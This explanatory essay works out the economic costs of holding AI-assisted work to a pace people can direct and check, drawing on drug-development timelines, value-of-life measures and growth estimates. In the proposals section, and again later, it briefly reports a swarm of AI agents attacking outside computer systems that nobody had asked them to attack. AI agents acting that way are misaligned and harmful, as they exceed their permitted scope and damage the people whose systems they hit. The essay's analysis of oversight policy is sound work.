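# The Costs of Holding AI-Driven Change to Human Working Pace

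## What a human-pace limit is and how its cost is counted

A human-pace limit is a rule or design that lets AI-assisted work change things no faster than people can direct and check. Its purpose is to give people time to catch mistakes and misuse before they do damage, since AI systems can produce code, designs and research results far faster than anyone can review them. The limit also delays medicines, scientific results and economic growth, and may delay some defences against dangerous AI. Economists have tools for valuing such delays, and governments use these tools for road safety and pollution rules, but applying them to AI requires some assumptions.

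Suppose an AI system proposes 200 experiments a day to a laboratory. The staff and equipment could carry out 40 of them, but a scientist must approve each one and gets through only 15. The limit therefore costs 25 experiments a day, not 185, because the laboratory could not have run more than 40 anyway. Those 25 are probably worth less than the 15 that go ahead, if the scientist chooses well, and some of them would have been errors. The cost also depends on how much the laboratory spends on reviewers, since a second scientist doing the same job would raise the limit to 30.

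Frontier pacing is a narrower policy than a human-pace limit and deliberately slows the improvement of the most capable AI models. Under frontier pacing, the laboratory could run its 40 experiments a day without approvals, but it would wait longer for a better model. A full pause, in which developers stop training more capable models, would keep the laboratory's AI at its present level but would not reduce the number of experiments it runs each day. The policies overlap in AI research, where a rule that people must direct and check each step in building the next model is a human-pace limit that also slows the improvement of the most capable models.

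### The proposals

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants AI kept at a speed and scale that people can manage. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks the reader to imagine running a large company in which everyone else works at one hundred times the chief executive's speed, and to consider when the boss's part would shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". The same worry applies in the laboratory, where a scientist who approves proposals without understanding them is not limiting anything.

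He proposes that we refuse to build systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and develop "Tool AI" instead. People would stay centrally involved in what a tool does and keep the key decisions. If a tool acts on its own, its makers would have to state the probability of a failure and justify that estimate.

Aguirre supports this with caps on computation, which he sets out in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. Governments would limit the total computation behind any model's output to 10^27 FLOP (the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs) and the speed of a running system to 10^20 FLOP per second. Both are starting values that could be adjusted, and chips could enforce a speed limit in hardware. By his rough conversion, 10^18 FLOP per second is about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the speed cap corresponds to about 100,000 of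 them. A system that size would still work much faster than its users, since Aguirre notes that ordinary systems in 2025 already wrote at ten times human speed. The caps therefore limit how powerful and fast AI can get, but the human-pace limit itself is his demand that people keep the decisions.

Aguirre admits that this will postpone cures, which he calls "a real cost" in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He thinks the cost is modest because researchers with good tools would still move quickly. He adds that medical advances would be of little use after a global conflict or a social collapse. Mainly, he argues that if humanity waits until it can build stronger AI safely, "almost everyone" still gets the rewards, whereas rushing could lose them for good. However, "almost everyone" leaves out the many people who would die during the wait.

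Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes that loss in personal terms while arguing for going slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that researchers found a cure for his father's fatal illness only a few years too late to save him, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He nonetheless wants companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination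 with authoritarian governments. He says that pacing does not mean halting, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The number of years needed is disputed.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed this with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His five principles include a speed limit meant to keep AI models from building their own successors without human understanding. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones.

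Eli Lifland, of the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, estimated how much delay such a rule would cause in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland assumed that the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small. The median estimate is that full automation of AI research would come about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day period, which Anthropic has promised to try, would delay the same milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively if companies kept to it throughout. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it. The forgone benefit, meaning the good that would have come sooner,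 or at all, without the limit, depends heavily on that potential.

Employees of the AI companies had already made a more cautious request in July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the programmer Simon Willison put the number of signers at 1,324, including Amodei, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The signers want the option of slowing down, which costs little until somebody uses it. They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

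*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, describes a much longer delay. The US and Chinese governments agree on a slowdown that each can verify, which puts off superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries then scale up slowly and, as co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*, disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A reader's comment under the announcement quotes a footnote in which real wealth per person still rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, and would rise further without the limits on AI progress and robot production. On those assumptions, the cost of waiting is the additional growth given up, plus the losses to people who die before the growth arrives.

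### Two paths over time

In each of these proposals the cost is a gap between two paths. One is the course of events without the limit, the other the course with it, and the cost is the sum of the yearly differences:

C = Σ [U(t) − L(t)] / (1 + r)^t

Here U(t) is the benefit in year t on the unlimited path, L(t) is the benefit that year on the limited path, and r is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later years. Once a limit is in force, the unlimited path can only be forecast, so people who disagree about what AI would have achieved will disagree about the cost by the same amount.

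The gap is temporary if a benefit arrives late and permanent if it never arrives. Suppose a treatment would prevent 50,000 deaths a year, and a limit delays it by two years. About 100,000 people die whom it would have saved, and from the third year on the gap is zero. If the limit means that nobody ever develops the treatment, the gap is 50,000 deaths every year. But an individual patient can die before a late treatment arrives, as Amodei's father did, and so never benefit from it.

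A limit may also slow the rate of progress instead of delaying everything by a fixed amount. If research runs at half speed, a cure due in year 4 arrives in year 8 and one due in year 10 arrives in year 20. The delay grows for as long as the limit lasts, so an estimate that assumes a fixed delay will be too low.

### Putting a price on the gap

To add lost lives to lost income, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL): the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The standard derivation runs as follows. Each of 10,000 people faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, so on average one of them will die. Each would pay $1,000 to remove the risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and the VSL is $10 million. In general it is the payment divided by the reduction in risk:

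VSL = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000

The $10 million in the example describes how people trade money against small risks of death, not the price of a named person's life or a sum someone has agreed to die for. Economists usually infer it from surveys or from the extra pay that dangerous jobs command. The figure doesn't extend well to large risks, because someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may be unable to pay $1 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk. This is a problem for anyone who applies the method to catastrophes, as the economist Charles Jones does when he calculates what a society should spend on lowering AI risk.

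The US Department of Transportation uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) keeps the method fixed and adjusts the figure each year for prices and real incomes. At $14.2 million per death, the 100,000 deaths from the two-year delay cost $1.42 trillion.

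The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the same whether the person had fifty years to live or two. The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) puts a value on each expected year of life instead. The simplest way to calculate it is to divide the VSL by the number of years a typical person in the underlying studies has left. If that is 40 years, a VSL of $14.2 million gives a VSLY of $355,000. A medicine that gives a patient five more years is then worth about $1.8 million, an eighth of its value under the VSL. The choice between the two measures matters a good deal when valuing medical progress, because many of the people who die of disease are old.

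Discounting converts future benefits into present ones. Analysts divide a benefit that comes t years from now by (1 + r)^t, so at 3% a death prevented in ten years counts for about $10.6 million instead of $14.2 million. At 7% it counts for $7.2 million. The rate also settles how much worse "never" is than "late". For a benefit that pays the same amount every year for ever, a delay of D years destroys a share of its present value equal to 1 − 1/(1 + r)^D:

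| Delay | Share lost at 2% | Share lost at 3% | Share lost at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| 2 years | 4% | 6% | 13% |
| 10 years | 18% | 26% | 49% |
| Never arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a higher discount rate, the same delay loses a larger share of a smaller total. A permanent benefit is worth 50 times its annual value at a 2% rate but only about 14 times at 7%, so a ten-year delay loses roughly nine years' worth of benefit at 2% and seven at 7%.

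The US government has not settled on a discount rate. According to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, an article by the environmental advocacy group EDGI, federal guidance long used 7% for investment and 3% for consumption. The Biden administration replaced both with 2% in 2023. President Trump then ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version of the guidance.

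In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dropped its longstanding practice of putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, and will weigh only the costs to industry (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). With a human-pace limit, deaths appear on both sides of the comparison, because the limit delays cures but also helps people avert disasters. An analyst who left out health in the same way would be weighing lost output against almost nothing.

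In February the Consumer Product Safety Commission returned to using one value of a statistical life (VSL) for all ages. In 2024 it had decided to value the life of anyone under 18 at twice the adult figure. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, that meant up to about $26 million for a child, which implies about $13 million for an adult. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who told it in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. Whether age should count is therefore still an open question inside the government, and a change in either direction would alter the estimated cost of delaying a medicine.

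Most published estimates of what delay costs apply these tools to something other than a human-pace limit. Some price the months that regulators take to review a drug, and others price a year's progress or a pause in AI development. Using a drug-review figure means assuming that people checking AI-assisted work would cause about as much delay as regulators do. A figure for a year's progress applies only if the limit removes a full year of it, and in the laboratory the equipment caused some of the delay. Estimates for a pause cover the delay of better models, which a human-pace limit may not affect. Lifland starts from a specific rule, but the rule is a form of frontier pacing, and he measures its effect in months rather than money. A direct estimate would need the laboratory's three numbers for the whole economy: how much work AI could propose, how much of it labs, clinics and factories could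 carry out, and how much people could check.

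## Which benefits a human-pace limit would delay

A human-pace limit delays work only when the work is waiting for people to direct or check it. If a laboratory's equipment could run only ten experiments a day, a scientist who can approve 15 would keep up, and the limit would cause no delay. Most research has several steps, though, and AI shortens some far more than others. The delay then depends on how much of the total time goes to the steps AI shortens most.

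### The speed-up formula

Let p be the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster AI makes that share. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The project therefore takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original length, which gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors help only with the part of a task that they can share, a principle now called Amdahl's law.

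Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two for design and analysis and eight for trials, so p, the share of the process that AI speeds up, is 0.2. If AI makes design and analysis ten times faster, they take 0.2 years and the drug takes 8.2. If a human-pace limit keeps the speed-up to twofold, because scientists have to understand each candidate molecule before moving on, design and analysis take one year and the drug takes nine. The limit delays the drug by 0.8 years, or about ten months. Even if design and analysis were instant, the trials would still take eight years, so AI that speeds up only design and analysis can never make the whole process more than 1.25 times as fast.

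In general, if a project originally takes T years, the delay is

delay = T × p × (1/s_limited − 1/s_unlimited)

and it grows in proportion to p. The same cap, twofold instead of tenfold, has very different effects on a ten-year project depending on how much of it AI can reach:

| Share of time AI can speed up | Years at tenfold | Years at twofold | Delay from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 | 9.0 | 0.8 years |
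| 50% | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 years |
| 90% | 1.9 | 5.5 | 3.6 years |
| 100% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 years |

### The timeline of a real drug

The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to find and design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. At the end of 2019, its scientists identified the protein that the drug blocks. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, told reporters that the company's record times for getting from nothing to a drug candidate worth developing are 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he said (Proffitt, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026).

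Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the first patient a dose in Phase 3, the large trial that comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The company's timetable, which Proffitt set out in July, comes to four:

| Step | Expected dates | Months | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Finding eligible patients at about 50 sites |
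| Finishing treatment and getting first results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 | Each patient's 52 weeks in the study |
| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 | Analysis and writing |
| Regulatory review | March to September 2030 | 6 | The regulator |

AI could most easily shorten the three months of analysis and writing. A rule that people must direct and check every page of the application would therefore delay approval by three months at most. Median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years, so at least half of the people diagnosed when the trial began will probably have died by the planned approval date. But nearly all of the wait for approval comes from recruiting and treating patients and from the regulator's review.

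A limit would have more effect on the design stage. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico reports taking an average of 13 months to reach a clinical candidate, against an industry average of two and a half to four years, which is a speed-up of 2.3 to 3.7 times. If a limit capped the speed-up at twofold, the stage would take 15 to 24 months, and the drug would arrive 2 to 11 months later. By comparison, Rentosertib's whole path, from the choice of protein to the hoped-for approval, takes almost eleven years. Insilico has a product to promote, so the true speed-up, and therefore the delay, may be smaller.

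AI may also shorten the trials. *Must AI cure cancer?*, from the newsletter Faster, Please, reports Goldman Sachs estimates that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and that AI could save about three of them. Roughly a year and a half would come from discovery, and much of the rest from finding patients and analysing data faster. If so, the 20% in the worked example is too low. A human-pace limit would still not lose all of the time saved, since a doctor has to examine and enrol each patient anyway.

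Goldman's analysts also looked at about 100 drug candidates that companies had developed with AI and estimated an overall success rate of about 10%, compared with roughly 6% historically. The largest gains were in the early trials. The formula leaves this benefit out because choosing better molecules produces more drugs, not just earlier ones. Scientists could keep most of the benefit under a limit by letting AI rank the molecules and approving the ranking themselves. If the rule were so burdensome that laboratories stopped using AI to screen molecules, some of those drugs would never be developed.

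### Fields without slow experiments

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall contrasts a mathematical proof, which someone can check against formal rules, with a prediction about a protein, which scientists have to test in a living system. The philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse had already argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI would speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

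The results of 2026 fit that expectation. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, and stated in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that a Claude model had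 found the core algorithm with no human input.

In these fields p is close to 1, so a human-pace limit could cause long delays. How long depends on what counts as checking. A person who read one line of Lean every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to read the 17-million-line proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. If a person may check the statement of the theorem and leave the steps to the computer, the delay is about a day. A 76,000-line version of the proof appeared on 25 November, and the same reader could finish it in a little over five weeks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both versions. AI can therefore reduce the delay by making its own output shorter and easier to check.

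The fields that a limit would delay longest are mostly not the ones where a year's delay does the most harm. Mathematics is one example, since a late proof seldom leads to deaths the way a late drug can. AI research is a possible exception, because better models could speed up work in every other field.

Even research done entirely on computers has limits. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that each model call and simulation uses time, energy and computing capacity, so researchers or their agents must still choose what to run. The paper cites OpenAI's internal measurements, which show faster code contributions and a record number of experiments per active experimenter. But more experiments may not speed up progress if the extra ones are less informative or if the largest training runs limit the pace.

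Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an above-trend result from one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A rule requiring human direction would mainly affect the other 12%, along with any changes that people had contributed to without really checking them.

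The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview that appeared on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October statement is the stronger evidence for the period it covers because it rested on measurements. But the share of the work that AI can speed up may have grown since then, and if AI begins to choose the experiments as well as write the code, a human-pace limit on AI research will delay progress more than the October figures suggest.

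### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, is the largest recent survey on the question. It covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom use AI every day. Those who reported a net time saving saved an average of nearly seven hours a week (*AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, THE Journal, 2026), and they reported putting most of that time back into research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that means doing the same work in about 33, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited through online panels, which may have drawn in too many frequent users of AI.

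About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. A laboratory with a year's worth of hypotheses waiting can run just as many experiments next month even if AI proposes only half as many new ones. The formula overstates the delay for such a laboratory because it assumes that each experiment has to wait for its own design stage.

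Such a laboratory could still lose something, because a longer list of hypotheses may contain better ones. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that he and his colleagues had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he thinks many are worth considering. If AI can pick out the most promising ones, the laboratory would lose little under a rule that slowed how fast AI proposes hypotheses but did not slow how it ranks them. Laboratories whose backlogs have shrunk would lose more, since they test ideas faster than they produce them.

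Scientists already do a lot of checking without any rule requiring it. Codreanu told Hall that of those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A human-pace limit adds delay only where it requires more checking than people would do anyway. In physical fields, as Gamble explains, checking a model's prediction means running the experiment, so the limit may add no separate step. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

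Scientists in OpenAI's data on its own users rarely left research entirely to AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that OpenAI collected in August and September from 1,819 academics with a special ChatGPT plan. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Requests for AI to carry out research on its own from start to finish made up 0.4% of messages, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). A rule against unsupervised research would hardly have affected these users during those months, but it would matter more at companies that already run large numbers of agents.

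The same researchers expect much more from AI in future. Of 250 respondents, 72% thought AI would save at least three years on an important discovery that would take ten years without it. They also estimated that their present work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. At that speed-up, the formula gives a saving of three years in ten only if AI speeds up about 63% of the time that a discovery takes, including any experiments. That is plausible in mathematics but would be hard to achieve in drug development. The respondents had applied for access to the plan and chosen to answer a survey about AI, so they are probably more hopeful than other scientists.

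### Two views of what sets the pace

The forgone benefit would be very large if Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is right. He expects that AI, once powerful enough, could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes this estimate alongside other predictions by AI company leaders. It agrees with the direction of the claims but is "cautiously ambivalent" about their size.

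Amodei thinks that even when intelligence is plentiful, progress will be limited by the speed of the physical world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, human rules and institutions, and the laws of physics. For instance, cells and animals grow at their own speed, and people must consent to trials. He thinks very capable AI could find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by designing better laboratory tests to replace slower ones.

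Amodei's estimate implies a tenfold speed-up. By the formula, that is possible only if AI can speed up work that takes at least 90% of the time, even if it does that work instantly. If trials take 80% of the time and AI can't shorten them, the most it can achieve is a 1.25-fold speed-up. His estimate therefore depends on trials getting much shorter, which he expects. He argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs work only a little, so researchers must study many patients to detect any effect. A drug that worked very well would need less testing, and he gives the fast approval of the COVID-19 vaccines as an example. Rentosertib will partly test this, since researchers might need fewer patients or less than 52 weeks to detect the effect of a drug that plainly halted the scarring.

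Running more projects at once could also achieve Amodei's figure. If AI could direct ten times as many good projects, and laboratories and clinics had room for them, a century's worth of drugs could arrive within roughly a decade even if each one still took eight years to test. On Amodei's view, a human-pace limit would do the most harm by restricting the number of projects. He imagines AI doing and directing nearly everything that biologists do, whereas under the limit the number of projects depends on how many scientists can direct them.

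The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from adoption, which they argue is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar speed, with people staying in control and spending more and more of their work supervising it.

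*How AI could slow scientific progress* applies a similar idea to research. The number of scientific papers doubles every 12 years, and research spending by the seven largest funders rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021, yet progress appears to have slowed. The essay compares speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. If that is right, an unlimited flow of AI-written papers could clog peer review and delay good work, and limiting that flow could speed up science.

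If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions already hold AI to about human pace, a human-pace limit would delay few benefits. It would also be less necessary, since people would have time to notice and correct mistakes anyway. Their view fits hospitals and drug trials better than software, where companies can deploy thousands of agents in an afternoon. The swarm of agents that attacked outside computer systems in the incident Amodei describes did not need any institution to adopt it first. A limit confined to such uses would delay some benefits and prevent some harm, while a limit on hospitals might do little of either.

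### How much human-directed tools would capture

Aguirre argues that tools in human hands can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". In Keep the Future Human, he writes that people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence. In nuclear physics, for example, he would rather give existing physicists powerful tools than build an artificial physicist. The formula can be used to test this claim if the tools count as the limited path and autonomous AI as the unlimited one.

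The fraction of the possible time saving that the tools capture is

(1 − 1/s_limited) / (1 − 1/s_unlimited)

and it does not depend on p at all. With twofold tools against tenfold autonomous AI, the fraction is 56%, which is well short of almost everything. With tenfold tools against hundredfold autonomous AI, it is 91%. Aguirre's claim therefore holds if people can work about ten times faster with their tools, and fails if checking holds them to twice their old speed. The survey's seven hours a week suggest that most scientists are still below twofold.

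Time saved on a single project is only one measure. In mathematics, where nearly all the work is open to AI, tools that speed up work tenfold would cut a ten-year problem to one year, and autonomous AI that is a hundred times faster would cut it to about five weeks. The tools save nine of the ten years. But if each result built on the last, mathematicians using the tools would solve ten such problems in a decade, while the autonomous system would solve a hundred. In the drug example, the tools delay the drug by only about two months compared with autonomous AI, because the trials take eight years either way. The drug arrives after 8.2 years with the tools and after 8.02 years with autonomous AI.

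## What a year of slower progress costs

If a human-pace limit delays some drugs by months and some mathematics by years, it slows the whole economy by an amount that nobody has measured. Economists usually approach such a loss by asking what slightly faster progress would be worth. Matt Clancy estimated this in April 2026, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, using arithmetic simple enough to check by hand. Clancy is an economist at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, where his team makes grants meant to speed up progress.

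He supposes that income per person in the United States grows by 2.1% for one year instead of its usual 2%, and then goes back to 2%. The country makes 5% more progress than usual that year, which equals about 18 extra days of normal progress.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra income: 0.1% of $90,000 per person | $90 a year |
| Over 25 years, until the average American, now about 40, retires at 65 | $2,250 per person |
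| Across 340 million Americans | $765 billion |
| Extra life expectancy: 5% of the usual yearly gain of 0.1 years | 0.005 years, or 1.8 days |
| At $282,000 per year of life | $1,410 per person |
| Across 340 million Americans | $479 billion |
| Income and health together | about $1.2 trillion |

The $90 recurs every year because new technologies build on old ones. An economy that gets 0.1% ahead and then grows at its old rate stays 0.1% ahead. For health, Clancy assumes that medical progress caused most of the long rise in American life expectancy, so 5% more progress adds 5% to the yearly gain. His $282,000 is the lowest value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) in the range that the US Department of Health and Human Services uses. At the top of that range, $1.5 million, the health gain alone would be $2.55 trillion.

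### What the trillion dollars depends on

The income gain is large mainly because it lasts 25 years. The first year brings only $30.6 billion, and if the economy would have caught up anyway after five years, the extra income would total $153 billion. A human-pace limit might well allow some catching up, because ideas waiting for a reviewer do not disappear. Once the limit ends, a laboratory with spare equipment could work through them quickly, but a clinic already running as many trials as it can would stay behind.

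Clancy also assumes that the gains are widely shared. The $90 and the 1.8 days are averages. The dollar total would be the same if a million people each got $30,600 a year and everyone else got nothing, but few would consider that as beneficial.

Clancy's rough version leaves out discounting, so $90 in 2050 counts as much as $90 today. A 3% discount rate reduces the value of the 25 payments from $765 billion to $533 billion. But the rough version also leaves out growth, and 0.1% of a larger income is more than $90. With 2% growth and 3% discounting, the income gain is about $680 billion, close to the original figure. Discounting reduces the health gain more, because people get the extra days at the end of their lives, about 40 years away for the average American. At 3%, the $479 billion shrinks to about $150 billion. Richer people would pay more for those days, which offsets some of the reduction.

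Clancy's fuller model, in *What is progress worth?*, deals with these shortcuts. It compares a future with the faster year to a future without it in which people receive just enough cash each year to be equally well off. The value of the progress is the sum someone would have to invest today, at a market interest rate, to fund those payments. The model also counts people not yet born, and Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) gives its horizon as 300 years. On the default settings, the answer is again $1.2 trillion.

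The agreement is partly luck, since a longer horizon raises the figure and discounting lowers it. An annual income gain of $90 per person that grows by 2% a year forever is worth $765 billion across the population at a 6% interest rate and twice that at 4%. Clancy's conclusion that small accelerations are worth a great deal holds at either rate, but the $1.2 trillion figure depends on a particular rate.

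### From a faster year to a slower one

By the same arithmetic, losing a whole year of American progress would cost about $25 trillion, which is 20 times the value of Clancy's boost and four-fifths of a year's output. Limiting change to human pace would cost less, because people working at that pace produced the usual 2% a year. The limit would take away only some of whatever AI would add to that.

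Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 3%, and speed up medical progress in proportion, while the limit holds growth to 2.5%. Each year under the limit costs five times Clancy's figure, or $6.2 trillion. If clinical trials set the pace of medical progress, so that AI would speed up only income growth, the cost is $3.8 trillion. If AI would add just 0.1 percentage points to growth and the limit halves that, the cost is at most $0.6 trillion. The estimate depends far more on the forecast of what AI would add than on anything in Clancy's method.

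Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has used Clancy's figure to argue against pausing AI. But Clancy's calculation leaves out harm, so any slowdown looks like pure loss, whatever dangers it might avert. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes a thought experiment in which a burst of faster work leaves all forms of progress a year ahead. That would include the means of making a dangerous virus as well as the vaccine against it. Krier's argument does show that a pause needs a large benefit to justify it, but it must also account for the growth that existing models would still add during a pause.

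### The return on research

Clancy starts from growth and treats progress as its cause. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, use the same link to find out what society gets for each dollar it spends on research. They imagine that a country stops all innovation for one year and then carries on with exactly the projects it would have done. It reaches every later level of productivity a year late, and is therefore poorer by one year's growth in every future year. The benefit of a year's innovation, divided by its cost, is

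benefit per dollar = (g / r) ÷ (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate and x / y is the share of national income that goes to research and development. For the United States, Jones and Summers take g as 1.8%, r as 5% and x / y as 2.7%. The top of the fraction is 36% of a year's output, and each dollar of research returns $13.30.

For estimating the cost of a delay, the 36% matters more than the $13.30. Using Clancy's figures for income and population, it comes to about $11 trillion. His own method gives $15 trillion for the income lost when a full year's progress is lost. The two methods share an assumption about growth and should give similar results, so the comparison is more a check on the arithmetic than independent evidence.

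Jones and Summers then test how low their estimate could go. Allowing for an average lag of six and a half years before research pays off cuts the return to $9.60. New ideas often need new machines, and counting all the extra capital as a cost cuts the return to $4. Even under very conservative assumptions, they find it hard to get below that. Including health gains, benefits to other countries and the quality improvements that inflation statistics miss can push the return above $20. All these estimates assume that productivity growth comes from deliberate investment. If half of it came instead from workers getting better at their jobs, the returns would halve.

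Jones and Summers also separate the average return on research from the return on a little more research. The latter return is closer to what a human-pace limit removes if scientists drop their least promising experiments first. In their calibrated models, the return on extra research is between 28% and 86% of the average, depending on how much today's discoveries help tomorrow's researchers. At the low end, doubling research effort raises the output of new ideas by only 17%.

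But they also cite a study of a leading venture capital firm, which found that partners' first scores for start-ups hardly predicted which ones would succeed. If scientists are no better at judging experiments, the ones they drop are worth about as much as the ones they keep, so the average return is the right figure to use. A limit would then cause larger losses in basic research, where nobody can tell early on what will matter, than in late product development.

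### The value of longer lives

National income leaves out most of the value of living longer. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimate it from willingness to pay, the most people would pay for a given reduction in their risk of death. In their model, a year of life is worth the income a person earns in it, the value of their free time, and the enjoyment they get from their spending beyond what it costs them. They scale the model so that the average value of a statistical life between the ages of 25 and 55 is $6.3 million. A year of life is then worth over $350,000 at about age 50 and less than half of that by 80. Because the value changes with age, delaying a treatment for heart disease and delaying one for childhood cancer have different costs, even if the treatments add the same number of years.

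Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 was worth $95 trillion, or $3.2 trillion a year, about half of national income over the period. Subtracting $35 trillion for the rise in health spending leaves a net gain of about $61 trillion. But for women in the 1990s, the extra spending exceeded the value of the extra years of life at every age except infancy. The estimate ignores improvements in the quality of life.

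Murphy and Topel estimate that a permanent 10% cut in deaths from all causes would be worth $18.5 trillion and a permanent 1% cut in cancer deaths nearly $500 billion, before subtracting the cost of achieving either. A one-year delay would lose only part of that value, roughly 3.4% at the 3.5% discount rate they apply to future births. The loss would be about $630 billion for the cut in all deaths and $17 billion for the cut in cancer deaths. Using the full $500 billion as the cost of a one-year delay in cutting cancer deaths would overstate it about thirtyfold.

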